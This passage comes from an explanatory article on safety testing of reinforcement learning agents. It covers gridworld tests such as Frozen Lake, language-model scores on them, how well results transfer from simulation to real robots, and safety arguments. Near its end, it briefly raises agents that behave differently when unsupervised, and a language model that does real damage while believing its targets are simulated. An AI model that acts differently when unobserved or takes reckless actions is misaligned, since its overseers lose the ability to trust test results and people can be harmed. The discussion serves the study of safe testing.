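| Lava moved by one cell, onto the short route | Enters the lava | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal |
| Lava placed on the agent's usual route, with a clear way around | Enters the lava | Enters the lava | Goes around |
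| Same map, lava in a new color | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal | May enter the lava |

The third test shows whether the agent avoids lava or has only memorized a safe route. The tester records the agent's usual route, then puts lava on it and leaves another route open. Changing the lava's color isn't enough to distinguish the two, because an agent that ignores lava passes easily, while one that recognizes lava by its color may fail.

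Real networks behave less predictably than the table, since any unfamiliar input can disrupt them. A useful control is a harmless change of the same size, such as moving a wall that isn't on any sensible route. If the agent also fails after this change, its problem isn't specific to lava.

Training on many random maps encourages the agent to observe the hazards, because no single route works on all of them. The test then has to use maps the agent hasn't seen. But Leike and colleagues point out that new maps of a familiar kind require less generalization than a type of change that was absent from training, so the two results belong in separate columns.

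### Language models on Frozen Lake

Since 2025, researchers have also used Frozen Lake to train and test language models, which read the grid as text and reply with moves. The models' scores are difficult to compare with those of other agents. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of 26.6% for GPT-4o and 23.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, neither of which had been trained on the task. A trained model with 0.5 billion parameters reached 21.5%. That figure matches the paper's result for a model trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, so the small model had probably not been trained on Frozen Lake either.

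These rates can't be compared directly with the higher 82.4% that is possible on the standard map, because the episodes stopped after ten moves. With the standard map and slip, even a perfect agent reaches the goal within ten moves in only about 4% of episodes. The maps in this test must therefore have been easier, and judging the scores requires knowing the best possible rate for those maps.

Training has since raised the scores. In *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025), a model with 0.5 billion parameters improved from 12.9% to a peak of 23.8%. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) reports 19.5% for a model of that size, 67.0% for one with 3 billion parameters and 85.0% for one with 7 billion. These are the highest scores during training, so they overstate how well a method does if its performance later declines. Success also fell as the researchers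 made the ice more random.

Dilkes and colleagues tested the effect of slip on a model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on random 4 by 4 maps without slip, where its average reward rose from −0.16 to 0.57, compared with 0.38 for an untrained model with 72 billion parameters. Training also raised its average reward on slippery ice, but only from 0.04 to 0.23, so some of what it learned carried over. They switched off the randomness in the model's word choice for the test, which is equivalent to setting ε to 0, whereas the 2025 *RAGEN* test left some of it on.

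Language models can also follow fixed routines. In one *RAGEN* example, the smallest model repeated the same plan regardless of what happened on the ice. In another, a larger model gave a poor command but slipped and reached the goal anyway, so training rewarded the mistake. *RAGEN-2* describes a subtler version called template collapse, in which a model's written reasoning looks varied but hardly depends on the grid it is given.

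Wang and colleagues detect this by checking whether the model's reasoning can be matched to the grid that prompted it. They calculate how likely the model would be to write the same text for each grid in a batch, then count how often the correct grid gives the highest probability. With 64 grids, reasoning that ignores the grid would match the correct one by chance about 1.6% of the time. In their training runs, the share of correct matches dropped before the success rate did, so it can serve as an early warning.

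### What the models already knew

A language model may have read about Frozen Lake before it plays, since the Farama Foundation's documentation includes the standard map and worked solutions are public. The 2025 paper *RAGEN* argues that such grids overlap very little with the models' training data. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) also treats Frozen Lake as unfamiliar, because a small model predicted the text of the grids poorly. But a model can still know the rules of the puzzle even if it hasn't seen a particular text layout.

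Some researchers try to hide which puzzle the model is solving. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) removes the rules from the instructions, so the model has to discover them on a 3 by 3 grid with two holes. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the letters A to D for the agent, goal, holes and ice, on non-slippery grids of up to 9 by 9. But its feedback after an episode mentions a hole or a goal, which could reveal the puzzle.

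Prior knowledge is hardest to rule out for the best results. In Gross's November 2026 study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each wrote three networks for the standard map, and all six had the highest possible success rate on the first attempt. The models received the environment's code, so they could have worked out the answer, but Gross can't rule out that they had seen the puzzle or its solution during training.

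Random maps with new symbols would help show whether a model is relying on text in its training data. The tester can calculate the best possible success rate for each map and compare it with the model's. If the model matches the best rate on the standard map but falls well short on new maps with the same size and slip probability, it is probably relying on that text.

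## What a benchmark result can say about a real controller

All of these tests run in simulation, and their results may not hold on real robots, cars or industrial plants. A learning method that does well on a benchmark may do badly on another task, and a policy that is safe in a simulator may be unsafe on hardware.

### The argument for toy tests

Leike and colleagues study safety in gridworlds because the learning problem is very simple and few other factors can explain the result. A simulated humanoid may fall over because of poor balance, too little training or a badly chosen reward, but there are fewer possible causes to check when an agent on a small grid walks into water that it can detect.

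They also call these environments "minimal safety checks". They argue that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in such a simple world is unlikely to behave safely in a real system, which is much harder to test.

This argument applies only to algorithms that fail the grid test, because passing an easy test is weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose half of all candidate algorithms would be safe in some real system, and that 95% of the safe ones and 60% of the unsafe ones pass the test. Failing then lowers an algorithm's chance of being safe from 50% to 11%, while passing raises it only to 61%.

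Even rejecting an algorithm because it fails a benchmark depends on safe algorithms rarely failing. If safe and unsafe algorithms both failed 40% of the time, the tester couldn't use a failure to tell them apart. This can happen when the environment doesn't test what it is meant to test. On the small Frozen Lake map, for example, the best possible policy falls in 17.6% of episodes.

*Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compares learning algorithms on two widely used versions of the one-legged robot Hopper, one from Gym and one from DeepMind. SAC, a popular algorithm, learned to hop in the Gym version but struggled in DeepMind's. MBPO and ALM, which learn a model of the robot, did at least as well as SAC in the Gym version but earned no reward in DeepMind's.

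The DeepMind robot has an extra joint, and its episodes continue after a fall, so it can lie on the ground earning no reward until time runs out. Letting episodes continue after a fall in the Gym version hurt MBPO but hardly affected SAC or ALM, so the difference in when episodes end doesn't explain the whole gap. A tester who had only the DeepMind version would have rejected two methods that hop well in the Gym version.

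Voelcker and colleagues also distinguish a benchmark from a simulator of a particular machine. An engineer with such a simulator can measure how it differs from the machine, train a controller in it and install that controller. An engineer cannot install a Frozen Lake policy on a real machine, because the policy is a list of moves for 16 cells. The engineer can reuse only the learning method, and applying it to a new task, with other sensors and rewards, produces a different controller.

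Toy tests are therefore most useful for finding out why a method fails. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) takes a similar view of academic benchmarks in general. It argues that they exist to advance science and recommends analyzing methods' behavior in detail rather than simply ranking them.

### Assumptions that fail outside the benchmark

*Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) notes that current benchmarks tend to use idealized environments that the agent can observe fully and that don't change over time. Safety benchmarks usually also assume that someone has labeled the hazards, that the agent can fail repeatedly without real consequences, and that one number captures the harm.

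Hazards that look like safe ground come without labels. At a disaster site, the floor may give way only when a robot touches it. In *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling*, Kadokawa, Matsunaga and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot with wheels to handle this without a camera or a map of the danger. The robot senses the loss of support through its joints and its own motion, keeps its balance and backs out.

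The designers still had to decide what counts as a collapse, and they simulated three kinds: sudden loss of support, gradual sinking and sideways slip. Leaving one kind out of training mainly reduced success on that kind. They say it is an open question whether the three are enough for other ways that ground can fail. The direction of travel also mattered. Policies trained on collapses only while driving forward retreated in over 85% of simulated trials when they entered forward, but in less than 20% when they entered backward.

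Free resets are the assumption that matters most for learning on hardware. In *Robotic World Model* (2025), a simulated robot collided more than 20 times on average during online learning because its policy exploited small errors in its learned model. These collisions helped correct the model in simulation, but each could damage a large legged robot, and automatic training would also need a way to return the robot to its starting position. Daneshmand and colleagues' recovery controller greatly reduced falls in simulation, but they explicitly make no claim that their method is practical on hardware. Even the race car that learned safely on a real track did so in separate episodes, and Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an unsolved problem.

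A driving agent can't always see the full state. A car approaching a parked van gets the same camera image whether or not a child is standing behind the van. A grid agent that knows its exact cell never has to slow down for something it can't see. Missing information also caused some of the collisions in *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance* (2026), where policies trained in simulation controlled a real robot arm in ten tests with fixed obstacles.

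The way a real system responds to its controller can also change over time. Frozen Lake's ice is equally slippery in every episode, but a valve in a chemical plant that once closed in two seconds may take four after a year of wear. A controller that has learned to close it at the last moment will then close it too late. The usual precaution is to vary such properties during training. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) did this for a small drone, varying its drag, thrust and command delays. This prepares the controller for the chosen ranges, but conditions outside them remain untested.

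The same study shows why one number may not be enough to measure the harm. Suppose one drone policy spends 20 steps too close to a wall in 5% of flights, and another spends a single step there in every flight. Both average one unsafe step per flight, so both would meet or fail the same limit on that average, even though the second policy has violations in 20 times as many flights.

Mestres and colleagues show that if the average number of unsafe steps per episode is at most δ, the share of episodes with any violation is also at most δ. Limiting the average therefore guarantees the same limit on the share, but it can reject policies that are safe enough. For example, a policy that spends 20 unsafe steps near a wall in 0.5% of flights averages 0.1 unsafe steps per flight. It fails a limit of 0.01, even though it meets the real target of violations in at most 1% of flights. Neither measure accounts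 for severity, so brushing a wall counts the same as hitting a person.

Finally, a test result applies to real use only if the controller behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Leike and colleagues cite the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. One of their grid environments tests for this problem with a supervisor who is sometimes absent.

A more capable system could also be wrong about whether its surroundings are real. For example, a language model testing the security of computers it has been told are simulated may act recklessly and do real damage if a misconfiguration has connected it to real ones. A gridworld agent can respond to a signal that marks supervision, but it does not represent whether its grid is real, so no gridworld score could reveal this problem.

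### Counting failures on hardware

Few recent studies train safe or risk-averse policies in simulation and then count failures on a real machine. Those that do usually run tens of trials, which is enough to expose large differences between methods but not to show that failures are rare.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most informative comparison. It tested policies trained only in simulation, running each one five times on a remote-controlled race car or ten times on a four-legged robot. One method was domain randomization, the standard approach, which trains a policy in many copies of the simulator with different physical properties, such as friction. Its policies met the cost limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both machines.

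Averaging over the copies is one reason for this. If half of the friction settings lead to a cost of 5 and the other half to a cost of 40, the average is 22.5, which meets a limit of 25. A robot on a real slippery floor still incurs a cost of 40. The other reason is that none of the copies may match the real machine. As and colleagues prove a bound that covers both:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average mismatch

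The mismatch is the distance between the next states that the simulator and the real machine would reach, and L measures how sharply the expected future cost changes with the state. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so small errors at each step can add up to a large difference in cost.

Nobody can measure the mismatch without the real machine, so the SPiDR method estimates it. At every step it runs several copies of the simulator from the same state and adds a cost proportional to how much their predictions vary. Friction barely changes where a car ends up on a straight, but the predictions vary widely in a fast turn, so the added cost pushes the policy to slow down there. SPiDR stayed within the cost limit on both machines. It also did the task better on the car, because the faster policies from domain randomization often overshot the target.

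The estimate is unreliable when all the copies leave out the same effect, because they will agree with each other and be wrong. SPiDR was still the only method that met the limit in a simulated version of the car task, where the test simulator included effects that the training simulator lacked.

As and colleagues also tested RAMU, which applies risk measures to uncertainty about the dynamics and is therefore the closest of these methods to the risk-averse objectives above. RAMU and SPiDR performed about equally well on simulated benchmark tasks. On the four-legged robot, RAMU followed its commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. RAMU ran with its default settings, so tuning might have helped, and the robot's task also differed from the benchmark tasks. Still, the benchmark scores alone gave no reason to expect such a gap. SPiDR was also tested on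 few trials, and a policy that completes ten trials without a fall could still have a fall rate as high as 26%.

Kadokawa and colleagues built their hazards in a 40 cm wide gap in a laboratory floor. They covered the gap with a sponge sheet that gave way or a rubber sheet that sank, or filled it with wooden blocks that slid or plastic balls that poured out. They trained five policies separately for each method and tested each policy five times on each hazard. Their own method succeeded in more than four out of five trials, on average, for every hazard except the sliding blocks. It did so without further training, although nobody has measured how closely the simulated forces match those of real ground.

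Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl within limits on its posture, and a drone to avoid obstacles. In simulation, their method had fewer violations than ordinary PPO. They report that the drone also avoided obstacles on hardware, but they don't give the number of flights or failures in the main text. They acknowledge that the experiments don't meet some conditions of their safety guarantee, such as the number of simulated episodes required for each update.

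### Do benchmark rankings hold elsewhere?

No study seems to have tested whether a ranking on Cliff Walking, Frozen Lake or a similar grid predicts failures on a robot. The closest evidence comes from robots that handle objects, and it concerns task success rather than safety.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5*, compared the rankings of nine robot-control models in simulation and on real robots. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.18 to 0.58, depending on the measure of performance. Performance dropped most between simulation and the real world on tasks that required precise alignment or complex contact, such as inserting tubes.

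*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) found somewhat better agreement among five policies, with a Kendall's tau of 0.60. If there were no ties, the simulator ordered eight of the ten pairs of policies correctly and two incorrectly.

The best agreement comes from *DREAM* (2026), which rebuilt the robot's surroundings in a simulator and used the same object positions and success criteria in simulation and in reality. The simulator ranked three policies correctly on both tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 between simulated and real success rates. Three policies have only six possible orders, so a random ordering would be correct on a given task one time in six. But the agreement makes sense, because the simulator was a copy of one workplace and not a general benchmark.

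Absolute scores in simulation can be too low or too high. In *DREAM*, simulated success was usually 7 to 14 percentage points lower than real success. In *UniBYD* (2025), a robot hand succeeded in more than 95% of simulated attempts but only 62% of real ones, so its failure rate rose more than sevenfold.

Results on one benchmark don't always predict results on another, either. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) rated robot policies on the Elo scale used in chess. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, rated 657 points higher on one benchmark than on another, which the paper gives as an example of what tuning a policy for a single benchmark can do. On the usual Elo scale, a player rated 657 points above an opponent would win about 98% of matches. Results on two benchmarks with two-armed robots predicted each other well. Similar tasks probably make prediction easier, but *Building2Building* (2026)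 notes that it is still unclear whether progress on games and robot tasks carries over to other fields, such as building control.

Safety rankings may well transfer from simulation to real controllers less reliably than rankings by task success. A few dozen trials are enough to show the general ability of a policy that succeeds half the time, but rare failures often depend on details of contact, timing or sensing that the simulator leaves out.

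### What a safety argument adds to a score

In aviation and other regulated industries, a developer must present a safety argument that states what a system may be used for and gives evidence that it is safe enough for that use. Regulators are still writing the rules for learned systems. In November 2025, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for specific areas of aviation.

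EASA's 2025 proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency will add reinforcement learning later. Industry standards also have this gap. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gives a target publication date of June 2026 for guidelines on aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a separate report on what those guidelines lack for reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027. Anyone certifying a controller trained by reinforcement learning will therefore have to build much of the argument without guidance written for that method.

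For a controller that drives a warehouse robot past the edge of a loading dock, the argument would start with the operating conditions, which aviation guidance calls the operational design domain. These might be a dry concrete floor, a speed of at most 2 meters per second and a maximum load. A failure rate means little without them, because it applies only to the conditions in which it was measured.

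Barrier functions can provide a bound on the chance of failure, as in the work of Majumdar and colleagues, but the theorem behind their bound assumes that the system's dynamics are fully known. If the developer estimates the dynamics from data, they have to account for the error in the estimate.

For a small controller, formal verification can prove that a rule holds in every state within a given range, not just in sampled ones, but the proof applies only under the operating conditions it assumes. If the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and slows by 2 meters per second every second, it needs 1.4 meters to stop from full speed. A verifier could prove that the controller always brakes at least that far from the edge. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the robot needs 2.4 meters and may go over the edge even though the proof is correct.

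A run-time monitor can check those conditions while the robot works and switch to a fallback when they no longer hold. Kadokawa and colleagues found that detection alone isn't enough. They tested two systems that detected a collapse and then commanded an ordinary driving policy to retreat. In simulation, these systems avoided a fall in fewer than 20% of trials, because the driving policy couldn't keep its balance once a wheel had lost support. The policy trained on collapses avoided a fall in more than 90%, even when the command to drive forward continued briefly after the collapse. Developers therefore need to test the monitor and the fallback together, in the emergency they are meant for.

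False alarms also need to be counted. The trained policy retreated unnecessarily in up to 10% of trials on each type of terrain, most often when it went down steps, which resembles a collapse. An operator who sees many false alarms may switch the monitor off.

The remaining evidence comes from operating the controller. EASA (2026) says its approach covers a system's whole life cycle, so the safety argument continues after approval. If a fleet of dock robots completes 30,000 crossings without a fall, the 95% upper bound on the fall rate is about one in 10,000, by the rule of three. This bound applies to the software and conditions recorded for those crossings, and the count restarts if the controller is retrained.

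### What "it avoids the cliff in 99% of runs" means

A score of 99% is odd on standard Cliff Walking because, without slip or exploration, a policy with one fixed action per cell either falls in every episode or never falls. The score must come from something else, and its meaning depends heavily on what that is.

| Source of the 99% | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 100 training runs, tested without slip or exploration | 99 policies that never fall and one that always does |
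| Episodes of one policy that still explores | Falls that are mostly due to random moves and may disappear when exploration stops |
| Episodes of one policy on the slippery grid, without exploration | A policy that hasn't learned to avoid falls, although one that never falls exists |

The number of runs also matters. One fall in 100 runs is compatible with a true fall rate of up to about 4.7%, whether the runs are episodes or separate training runs.

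With these details, the claim supports the narrow conclusion that this policy falls in about 1% of episodes, and probably in fewer than 5%, on this grid with these settings. It doesn't show that the agent would give up any average return for safety, that it rarely fell during training, or that it would avoid a cliff somewhere else. It also doesn't give a failure rate for the dock robot.

Suppose instead that the 1% came from a good simulator of the dock robot itself. If the robot and the simulator differ in at most one step in 1,000, the real failure rate over a crossing of 15 steps can be up to 1.5 percentage points higher than the simulated one. A real controller may make 50 decisions per second, so a ten-second crossing would take 500 steps, and the same mismatch could raise the failure rate by as much as 39 points. These are worst cases, since most differences don't lead to a fall, but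 the score alone isn't enough to rule them out.

Even a true rate of 1% would be far too high. A robot that passes the edge 200 times a day would fall about twice a day. To keep falls to one every ten years, the rate would have to be about one in 730,000 passes, or 7,300 times lower. Showing this by testing alone would take about 2.2 million passes without a fall, which is 30 years for one robot. The safety argument would have to rely mostly on other protection, such as a raised edge that stops the wheels or a separate sensor that cuts the power near the drop.
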